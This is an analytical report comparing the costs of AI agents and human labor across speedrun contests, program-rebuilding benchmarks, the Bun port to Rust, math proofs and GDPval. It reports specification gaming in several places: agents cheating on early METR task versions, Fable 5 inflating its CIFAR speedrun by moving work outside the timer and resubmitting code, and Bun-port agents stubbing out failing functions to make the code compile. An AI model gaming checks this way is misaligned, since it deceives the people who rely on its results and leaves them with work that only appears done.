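In an earlier study of the contest's history, METR found four records that listed an AI agent alongside a human contributor. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions fairly shallow, but not clearly shallower than the human records from the same period. Nobody disclosed what the four agents cost, how many failed attempts came first, or how much people guided them.

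### What a 1% speedup costs people

For the July 2026 study, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. The contestants estimated that they had spent a total of 142 hours on six of those records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the effort involved, which came to about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% below the contestants' own, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, roughly the pay of a junior AI researcher earning $300,000 a year, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The whole contest took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

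These figures are uncertain because the multiplier comes from only six records. Its 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62 puts the cost of a 1% speedup between about $1,600 and $3,900. The model was also poor at estimating how long individual records took. Its estimate was about seven hours for one that had taken its author 40, most of them spent reading and experimenting before writing a small patch.

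METR's estimate leaves out some human work, which makes people look cheaper than they are. It does not count the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contestants reported spending on background thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of that contestant's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the pair reported. The estimate also leaves out people who tried for a record and never set one, whereas an agent's cost includes every failed idea.

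METR has better support for treating the cost as constant over a small range. From January 2025 onward, the cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed, even as training time fell by about half. Before that, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly adopting techniques that other researchers had already worked out.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR ran six models once each, with up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and computing over five days. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100 chips and could run experiments in parallel. Agents often stop before they have tried very hard, so the harness kept prompting them to continue.

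The runs started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. METR had first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, but the models showed too much knowledge of later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". None of the tested models showed any knowledge of records after number 78. However, record 78 already included some improvements found by agents, so under the apple-picking model a few of the easiest improvements had been taken.

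Agents had also tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR let them edit only the model and its training loop. Separate, protected programs kept the time, confirmed that the model started untrained, and calculated its error.

A 1% speedup at this stage saves less than 0.9 seconds, and training times vary from run to run. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was only lucky, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650. METR checked each claimed improvement by running it more than 40 times. These runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Those gains match one or two typical human records.

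METR then asked the contest's maintainer which changes were good enough to merge into the shared code. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The "coolest one" was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the schedule and give the last stage of training a larger share of it.

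The maintainer rejected changes that exploited the contest's exact target. Opus 4.8 made its program train past the planned end and stop at the first check that reached the required error. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. Freezing late in training is a reasonable technique, but both changes were too closely fitted to one number to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer called most of the remaining changes "fiddling with knobs", which would be acceptable in the contest but not much help with other models.

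The mergeable share is the fairer figure to compare with people, because METR's human price counts only records that the contest accepted. On that basis, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9%, which would cost about $2,250 in human labor, and GPT-5.5 gained about 0.5%. If each run used its full $10,000, the ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 8 for GPT-5.5. These poor ratios are consistent with the positive horizons because the agents made most of their gains early and then kept spending.

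### How far the result depends on the human price

METR recalculated the two best horizons, before any deduction for unmergeable changes, with a much lower and a much higher human price.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the human price gives the speedup at which the two curves cross. For Opus 4.8, this is 0.12% in the first row, 1.32% in the second and 1.44% in the third. Above $2,500, the agent's curve is so flat that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the human price. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget, so it must rest on the assumption that the final gain would hold at higher spending. The horizon is far more sensitive to the human price between $1,000 and $2,500, where a price 2.5 times as high makes Opus 4.8's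 horizon 27 times as long, because at $1,000 people overtake the agent before it has found anything substantial.

METR argues that such errors matter less for comparisons between models, but that is only partly true here, since GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row and well behind in the other two. But the known omissions all make the human price too low, so the first row is probably the least realistic. Even the longest horizon in the table is much smaller than the $250,000 of human labor behind the contest's records, and METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed very little to the contest's progress.

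### Experiments made up most of the bill

In most of the runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments and the rest on tokens, so a $10,000 run would have used about $1,000 to $3,000 of inference. A person would charge about $3,750 for the full 1.5% gain that Opus 4.8 achieved, so the agent cost about 2.7 times as much as a person. Counting only inference would make the agent look cheaper, at 0.3 to 0.8 times the person's cost.

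The expenditure horizon is much less sensitive to this. METR thinks its harness used the chips wastefully and that a better one could get the same gains for less. But even if the agent had reached its full 1.5% for almost nothing, people would still have caught up at about $3,750, not far above the measured $3,300, because the agent had run out of improvements it could find.

The human price, by contrast, excludes computing, which makes people look cheaper and shortens the agents' horizons. The effect is probably small, because the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One had 18 records and the other eight, so computing would add roughly 5% to 14% to the $3,600 of labor in an average record. Including it would lengthen Opus 4.8's horizon by a few hundred dollars.

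People and agents evidently work on the problem differently. The contestants did most of their testing on a single chip, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents had 32 chips and mostly tried variations. Trying variations is affordable when a test takes under two minutes, but METR notes that testing a change to the training of a leading commercial model may cost millions of dollars in computing.

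### Newer models and other problems

The newest models in METR's study are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are now several releases old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out at the time that the study didn't cover Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Later experiments include those three, but they measure effort in days or tokens and have no human cost curve, so they can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon.

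The largest is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training AI models, ran 18 models on a different track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimizer. The agents had eight H200 chips and no internet access. They started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needs 2,600.

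| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Two runs of the same model typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the early gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be luck, but the 170-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 probably isn't. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its progress slowed sharply, but it didn't plateau as METR's agents did.

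Prime Intellect attributes the differences mainly to how the models ran their experiments, since almost all of them came up with the same winning ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed.

It is hard to say whether Fable 5 was good value. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per H200, its 8.7-day run on eight chips cost about $5,000 before tokens, and it reduced the number of steps by about 17%. METR estimated that each 1% reduction on the main track takes people about two hours with a borrowed idea and about eight times as long with an original one. At those rates, the same improvement would cost about $5,000 in human labor if it consisted of known techniques and about $41,000 if people had to invent everything.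 The lower figure may be closer, because Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the ingredients of the best runs resembled published work. If so, Fable 5 was no cheaper than human labor.

Prime Intellect also cites a less favorable result from NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology. Agents given about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

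A smaller contest, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip, suggests that newer agents can find less obvious improvements. In Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. Contestants in larger image contests already used this technique, but nobody had applied it to this one. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea but wrongly assumed that an existing solution included it.

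Before the audit, Fable 5's improvement appeared to be 22%. Some of the difference between that figure and the audited one came from moving work outside the timed part of the program, submitting identical code repeatedly in the hope of being assigned a faster machine, and letting the chip cool for 60 untimed seconds before the timed run. People had to do a lot of checking to find and remove these effects, and the cost of their time should be included in the agent's cost.

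### The missing curve for people working with AI

METR measured agents alone and estimated the cost of people alone, but most researchers now use the two together. In principle, a person who uses an agent sensibly should do at least as well as either, since they can always decline its help. In the apple-picking example, a person and an agent that only take turns still pick 51% of the apples for $6,000, compared with 45% for people alone. METR's curve for such teams is hypothetical, and METR warns that the benefit isn't guaranteed, because people did worse with AI than without it in one of its earlier experiments.

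Public contests include many examples of people and agents working together, but they provide no way to measure the value of that teamwork. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 spent two weeks and about 14,000 chip-hours on the optimizer track and beat the best human entry of the time by 60 steps. But the company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, though an important early intervention reminded the agents to keep improving on each new record. The agents also relied heavily on ideas that human contestants were publishing during the run. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

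OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a model-training contest with more than 1,000 participants, many of whom used coding agents. OpenAI found that the agents made experiments cheaper and entries harder to review. The contest had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more participants achieved per dollar by using agents. Contests like this also make it harder to estimate what people can do alone, because a record credited to a person may be partly an agent's work.

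Measuring the team curve properly would take a randomized experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot for one. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 saves money if it adds less than that in token and computing costs. However, the pilot had no group working without AI.

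A full version would add that group and a set of agents working alone, and would track each participant's score against total spending. The two human groups alone would cost $200,000, with 20 people in each group and $5,000 per person.

The budget would have to be in dollars, because a budget in hours would not count the agent's spending. At $150 an hour, a person working alone could buy about 33 hours of labor with $5,000. If a person working with an agent spent $2,000 of that on tokens and experiments, only 20 hours of labor would be left, and the person would have to get 1.67 times as much done per hour to break even.

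## What whole projects have cost in inference

Most of the tasks discussed so far take a person hours or days. There is less evidence about larger projects, and most of it comes from people describing their own successes. The main exception is MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, which reports failures too.

### Rebuilding programs without the source code

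In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but can't look inside. It gets the program's documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. To count as solved, the rebuilt version has to match the original's output exactly on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, so the agent can't pass by storing the right answers. Epoch AI also moves the agent's code to a separate environment before scoring it, so the code can't call the original program. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

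Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in a 14-hour run that cost $251. The same work would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour, or $6,000 a week, that would cost between $12,000 and $102,000. The run therefore cost between about 0.2% and 2% as much as the human work, compared with the 3% typical of METR's shorter tasks.

The one test that the rebuilt gotree failed involves a niche command for editing date annotations, according to Epoch AI. If an engineer needed a full day to fix that command, the repair would cost $1,200, almost five times as much as the run. The cost ratio would then be between 1.4% and 12%.

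Other runs on gotree had similar costs. The MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt the program in several programming languages for $100 to $400. The estimate of human time is less precise, with an upper end more than eight times its lower end.

At least one run got a perfect score on 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs, and the best run on another four passed more than 99% of the tests. Those figures pool the best results from every model, and individual models did worse. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%.

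Models generally passed at least 90% of the tests even on programs they failed to solve. The value of these nearly complete programs is hard to estimate. A buyer who needs only the common features might be able to use one, but anyone who wants to finish it has to learn thousands of lines of unfamiliar code first.

Accounts of the largest programs conflict. Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with about 61,000 lines of code, while The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. The two accounts may use different standards for success, since the paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt despite the failed test.

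One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI gives the cost of this run but not its result. If The Decoder is right about the large tasks, the run fell short of a perfect score.

Even so, trying the AI may have been a reasonable gamble. Epoch AI believes the most complex programs would take an engineer months, and three months of an engineer's time would cost about $78,000. Trying the AI first and hiring the engineer only if it fails would save money on average if the AI had better than about a 1 in 30 chance of success. That threshold is so low only because checking the result with the tests costs almost nothing.

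Epoch AI uses a different setup for the leaderboard it keeps updating, so its scores can't be compared with those from June. It drops the small programs and has each model rebuild the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, so the 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit. An attempt that used all 10 billion tokens would cost about $2,000 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $10,000 on GPT-6 Astra, if nearly all of them were cached.

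In MirrorCode, newer models didn't always cost less than older ones. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

### Whether the models remembered the programs

The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. If a model learned how gotree works from that data, it could skip much of the exploration that an unfamiliar program would require, and $251 would understate the cost of rebuilding a private program of the same size.

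Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization can't explain all of the results. But the programs also differ in difficulty, which makes this a weak test of how much memorization helps. Epoch AI accepts that memorization may contribute, though it expects the models' ability to carry over to code they have never seen. Comparing the cost of rebuilding public and private programs of similar difficulty would be a better test.

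A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) makes a different objection, that many of the programs are collections of separate functions with little architecture. If so, an agent can write one function at a time and run the visible tests after each, which is the favorable case of a long task divided into checked pieces. The objection seems fair for a toolkit like gotree, which has more than 40 commands, but less so for a configuration language like pkl. It also suggests that the number of weeks a person would need to write a program is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent.

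### The bill for moving Bun to Rust

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to manage memory. After years of crashes and memory leaks, he had AI agents translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

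Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote each change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change and none of the writer's reasoning. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed before turning to the failing tests.

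Sumner gives the number of tokens of each type but not the prices. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* puts the launch price of Fable 5 at $10 to $50 per million tokens, which fits $10 for input and $50 for output. At those rates, the uncached input and the output account for $93,500. The remaining $71,500 is almost exactly $1 per million cached tokens.

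| Type of token | Number | Fable 5 price per million | Cost | Cost at Fable 5.2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 | $47,200 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 (inferred) | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | | $165,500 | $89,200 |

Rereading cached text was the largest expense, at about 44% of the bill. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote. Without the lower rate for cached text, the same work would have cost more than $800,000, close to what people might have charged for it. At the prices of Fable 5.2, released four months after Sumner's post, the bill would be 46% lower, and three-quarters of the saving would come from its lower cached rate.

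These are list prices that no customer paid, since Anthropic employees don't have to pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026). According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, Anthropic's own cost was probably lower because it sells tokens at a margin. An outside company planning a similar port would still have to budget for the list price.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken about a year for three engineers who already knew the code. At $6,000 a week each, they would have cost $936,000, which makes the cost ratio about 18%. This is far higher than gotree's ratio, and each line of original code also cost about 20 times as much, at 31 cents compared with 1.6 cents. The extra reviewing agents probably explain some of the difference. Bun also has to work on six combinations of operating system and chip, and real users depend on features that a benchmark could leave out.

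Nobody saved the $936,000. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent a year on the port, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. Realistically, the team would have kept Bun in Zig and fixed its memory bugs one at a time. The port was therefore worth $165,000 only if a more stable Bun is worth that much, regardless of what three engineers would have charged.

### What the Bun bill leaves out

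The token bill doesn't include Sumner's time. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At 12 hours a day and $150 an hour, this supervision would cost about $20,000. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began to interfere with each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Someone who knew Bun less well would probably have taken longer to notice these problems.

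The bill also leaves out the cost of the computers that ran the tests. Before the merge, the team's servers ran at least some of the tests on 135 versions of the code, and a full run consisted of 142 jobs across the six platforms.

A larger omission is the test suite, which already existed. It contains about 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the new version without translation. If each test had taken just ten minutes to write, the suite would have cost about $1.5 million in labor, more than the estimated cost of having people do the port. Bun's team needed those tests anyway, but a company without them would have to write many of them before it could trust a port like this.

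Sumner's token count covers only the work up to the merge. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Some came from code that looks nearly the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One line, for example, both checked a result and updated a list of files. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust removes checks of that type from the finished product, so the list stopped updating for users even though it still updated in the developers' test builds.

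If each regression took a day to fix, the repairs would add about $23,000. Adding supervision as well would bring the total to about $208,000, or 22% of the human price. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because three engineers rewriting half a million lines would also have made mistakes. Since the merge, the team has also run 11 rounds of AI security review, and it now tests Bun's parsers continuously with random inputs, but some of that work would have been worth doing on the old version too.

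### Kelley's objections

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) disputes both the safety and the benefits of the port. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but some of the objections are specific enough to assess on their merits.

One of Kelley's objections is that Sumner relied on the test suite to justify merging a million lines of unreviewed code. The same suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the Zig version, so Kelley asks why anyone should trust it to catch bugs in the Rust version.

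This is a good argument against treating the tests as proof that Bun is correct, but a weaker one against the port, which only had to behave like the old version, bugs included. The 19 regressions do show that the tests missed some differences. "Unreviewed" is also a little too strong, because Sumner reports reading a lot of the new code next to the old and checking that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies, though one person can't have read a million lines carefully in 11 days.

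Kelley also argues that the port gets credit for improvements that didn't require it. Sumner attributes a 2% to 5% speedup to an optimization across programming languages, which Kelley says Zig had supported throughout Bun's existence. By Sumner's own account, much of the reduction in program size came from separate engineering work. Kelley also thinks a team removes bugs mainly by spending time on them. If that is right, the fair comparison is with what $165,000 of engineering time, a little over half a year for one person, could have done for the Zig version, which nobody has tried to estimate.

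Some of the benefits are harder to explain without the port. Bun's new version fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one, and Sumner credits several of the fixed memory leaks to Rust's automatic cleanup. The team had earlier tried to fix one large leak in Zig but never shipped the change, partly because, without automatic cleanup, they were less confident that it was safe.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a reply from an outside developer, defends the port as "understandable, serious, and well executed". It cites the written guide, the trial run and the repeated reviews as evidence of real engineering. Kelley had doubted that the technology could do the job, but admits that it did. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed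 copy. Weeks of use by many people are better evidence that the port works than the tests alone, although Claude Code may not use every part of Bun.

### What a proof costs

The reported bills for mathematical proofs are much smaller than Bun's. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra found the solutions. OpenAI priced the tokens at about $2,000, using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates because Astra wasn't yet on sale.

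It is not entirely clear whether the $2,000 is for each problem or for all ten. Willison took it as an upper limit for each problem, but OpenAI refers to the total number of tokens needed to solve "these problems", which suggests about $200 each. Either figure is far less than the cost of a mathematician's time, and checking the proofs added little. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten proofs come with complete versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

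The more important uncertainty is how much OpenAI spent on failed attempts. It describes the ten results as a selection, and Willison notes that it didn't report how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The $2,000 therefore covers only successes, and counting Irregular's hacking runs the same way would have badly understated their cost.

The controlled test in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives a better idea of the full cost. It used 68 open problems, chosen for interest and difficulty from a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to give its answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). If every attempt used its full budget, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $20,400, or $10,200 per proof.

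That is about 50 times OpenAI's apparent figure of $200. Much of the gap could come from including the cost of failed attempts. If OpenAI's model had also solved only 2 of every 68 problems it tried, at $200 a try, each proof would have cost $6,800. The problems and models were also different, and OpenAI could choose which questions to attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which disclose little about the experiments behind them, so outsiders can't separate these explanations.

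Even $10,200 is a low price for settling an open problem. It would buy 68 hours of a mathematician's time at $150 an hour, and few mathematicians could expect to resolve one of these questions in under two weeks. But the ratio of AI cost to human cost is undefined for a problem that people have tried and failed to solve, because there is no human cost to compare against.

Research with a less exact target can cost much more. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptographic methods, according to Willison. Anthropic told the model to ignore "low hanging fruit" and look for findings that were hard to make.

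### Projects that nobody reports

Failed attempts could matter even more for large software projects, where each one is expensive. Suppose every attempt to port a program like Bun cost $165,000, and a failed attempt left nothing usable. The AI would be cheaper than the $936,000 human price only if more than about 18% of attempts succeeded. We can't tell from a few published successes whether the success rate is 20% or 90%, because companies have little reason to write about ports they abandoned.

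But failed ports would probably cost less than successful ones. Sumner planned to test the idea for a week and didn't expect it to work. Within a few days, a large share of the tests were passing, which was a good reason to continue. If they had kept failing, Sumner could have stopped with much of the money unspent. Developers wouldn't have this early evidence in a project without good tests.

The people who report these costs often have a stake in them. Sumner works for the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI reported the cost of its own model's proofs. This probably affects the choice of projects and the human estimates more than the token counts, which come from usage records.

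The human estimates could also be too low. According to Gergely, rewrites usually take far longer than planned, because the old program keeps gaining features while the new one is being built. A rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18. If Sumner's estimate was too low by the same factor of two, porting Bun with human engineers would cost almost $1.9 million, and the cost ratio would be about 9%.

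Ports also suit AI unusually well, because the old program already defines the right behavior. Gergely thinks a company needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite to repeat what Bun did. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls $165,000 an incredible deal but says Fable is best at focused tasks where success is clearly defined.

*What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes building a new application of 861,601 lines between March and July 2026. The work consisted of 696 user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user should be able to do. Automated tests can check whether the code does what a story specifies, but a new application has no old version to match, so a person has to judge whether the result is what users wanted. If that took an hour per story, the checking would cost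 about $104,000, nearly two-thirds of the token bill for the Bun port.

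## Comparisons with the price of human labor

Analysts usually choose the hourly rate for human labor in a cost ratio. The comparisons so far have mostly used $120 or $150, which is reasonable for an American software engineer but far too high for many other jobs. Doubling the rate halves the ratio of AI cost to human cost, and two defensible rates can differ by much more than a factor of two.

### Choosing a wage

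The right wage to compare against depends on what the buyer would do without the AI. Salaries are the easiest figure to find. *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, prices human labor at the median hourly wage for each occupation in US government statistics. But an employer also pays payroll taxes and the cost of insurance, equipment, holidays and meetings.

Suppose an engineer earns $156,000 a year, which is $75 for each of 2,080 paid hours, and the employer's other costs for the engineer add 40%. The employer then spends $105 per paid hour. If only 1,500 of those hours go into project work, each project hour costs about $146, nearly twice the hourly wage.

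Full employment cost is the right figure for a company deciding whether to hire one fewer person. A company that keeps all its staff saves no wages when an agent takes over a task. It gains the value of whatever the employee does instead, which could be more or less than the employee's pay.

For work that a company would outsource, the natural comparison is the freelance price, which can be surprisingly low. The freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cost $633 and took 28.9 hours on average, or about $22 an hour. Much of the work is design, video and audio. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than one of these projects.

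### Whose hours to count

People who know a project well can be many times faster than newcomers. When Kwa, West and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

A software fix that takes a newcomer ten hours would cost $1,200 at a contractor's rate of $120 an hour. If an agent completes the same fix for $36, including failed attempts, it costs 3% as much.

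| Who would otherwise do the work | Hours | Hourly price | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor new to the code | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | 3% |
| New employee, full employment cost | 10 | $105 | $1,050 | 3.4% |
| New employee, salary only | 10 | $75 | $750 | 4.8% |
| Freelancer at the Remote Labor Index average | 10 | $22 | $220 | 16% |
| Maintainer, 5 times as fast | 2 | $105 | $210 | 17% |
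| Maintainer, 18 times as fast | 0.56 | $105 | $58 | 62% |

The agent costs the same in every row, but the ratio between human and agent costs varies twentyfold. If a maintainer also spends 15 minutes checking the fix, the total rises to about $62, which is only 5% of the contractor's price but more than the fastest maintainer would have cost without the agent.

The freelancer row is a little artificial, because few people would fix unfamiliar software for $22 an hour. The maintainer rows are realistic for a company whose maintainers have time to spare. If they don't, or if the people who understood the code have left, the newcomer is the better comparison. An agent usually starts as a newcomer too, so the newcomer's time is also the fairer measure of ability, but the maintainer's time is often what a company would save.

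### What review does to the savings in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long review takes instead of assuming a figure. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 mostly digital occupations with high total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim.

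The cost analysis uses 220 of these tasks. Experts in each occupation chose the better of two unlabeled outputs, one from a model and one from a professional. The average task takes a professional 404 minutes, which is worth $361 at median wages.

GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the human experts, which implies a cost of about $0.76 per task. But it won only 39% of the comparisons, and an expert needed an average of 109 minutes, or $86, to assess an output. If an expert redoes every task that the model loses, the earlier formula, C + r + (1 − R)H, gives $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307 per task, which reduces the cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

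| Model | Win rate | Raw cost advantage | One attempt, then redo | Retry until an output wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than doing without it. GPT-4o has by far the largest raw advantage, yet it is the only model in the table that makes the work more expensive, because an expert has to find each of its many failures. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on quality, with 47.6% of its outputs at least as good as the professional's, but Patwardhan and colleagues couldn't get cost estimates for it.

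The choice of wage hardly affects these figures once expert review is included, though it matters a lot when only token costs are counted. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. Raising all wages by half would increase GPT-5's raw cost advantage from 474-fold to 711-fold, but its advantage after review would stay at 1.18-fold, because the expert's time makes up nearly all of the cost on both sides.

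The assumed hours matter much more. The 109-minute review time comes from graders who were new to the task and had to read the request and its files first. A professional who had assigned the task would already know the material. If review took 30 minutes, the advantage would rise to about 1.5-fold with one attempt and nearly 6-fold with unlimited retries.

The formula may understate the cost of using GPT-5, because it leaves out the time spent preparing the full written request and files that come with each task. Someone doing their own work wouldn't need to write such a request. If writing it took an hour, it would add $54 to the $307, and the saving from GPT-5 would disappear. Shorter requests would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length.

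The cost also depends on the standard for redoing work. A second group of experts rated about 29% of the losing outputs, or about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs, as bad or catastrophic. A buyer who redid only those and accepted the rest would spend about $151 per task, a 2.4-fold cost advantage. The accepted work would often be somewhat weaker than the professional's, but many business documents don't have to be the best available.

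At 76 cents a task, using every output without review would save about $360 per task. But about 3% of the losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all outputs, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. Skipping review would therefore lose money if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, even ignoring the outputs that were merely bad.

### Newer results on professional work

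GDPval scores rose quickly after the first release. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. If review still cost $86 and the model itself cost little, having the model try each task once and an expert redo the failures would give a 2-fold cost advantage, or 1.6-fold if ties count as failures. Even a free model that always won would give only a 4.2-fold advantage unless review got faster.

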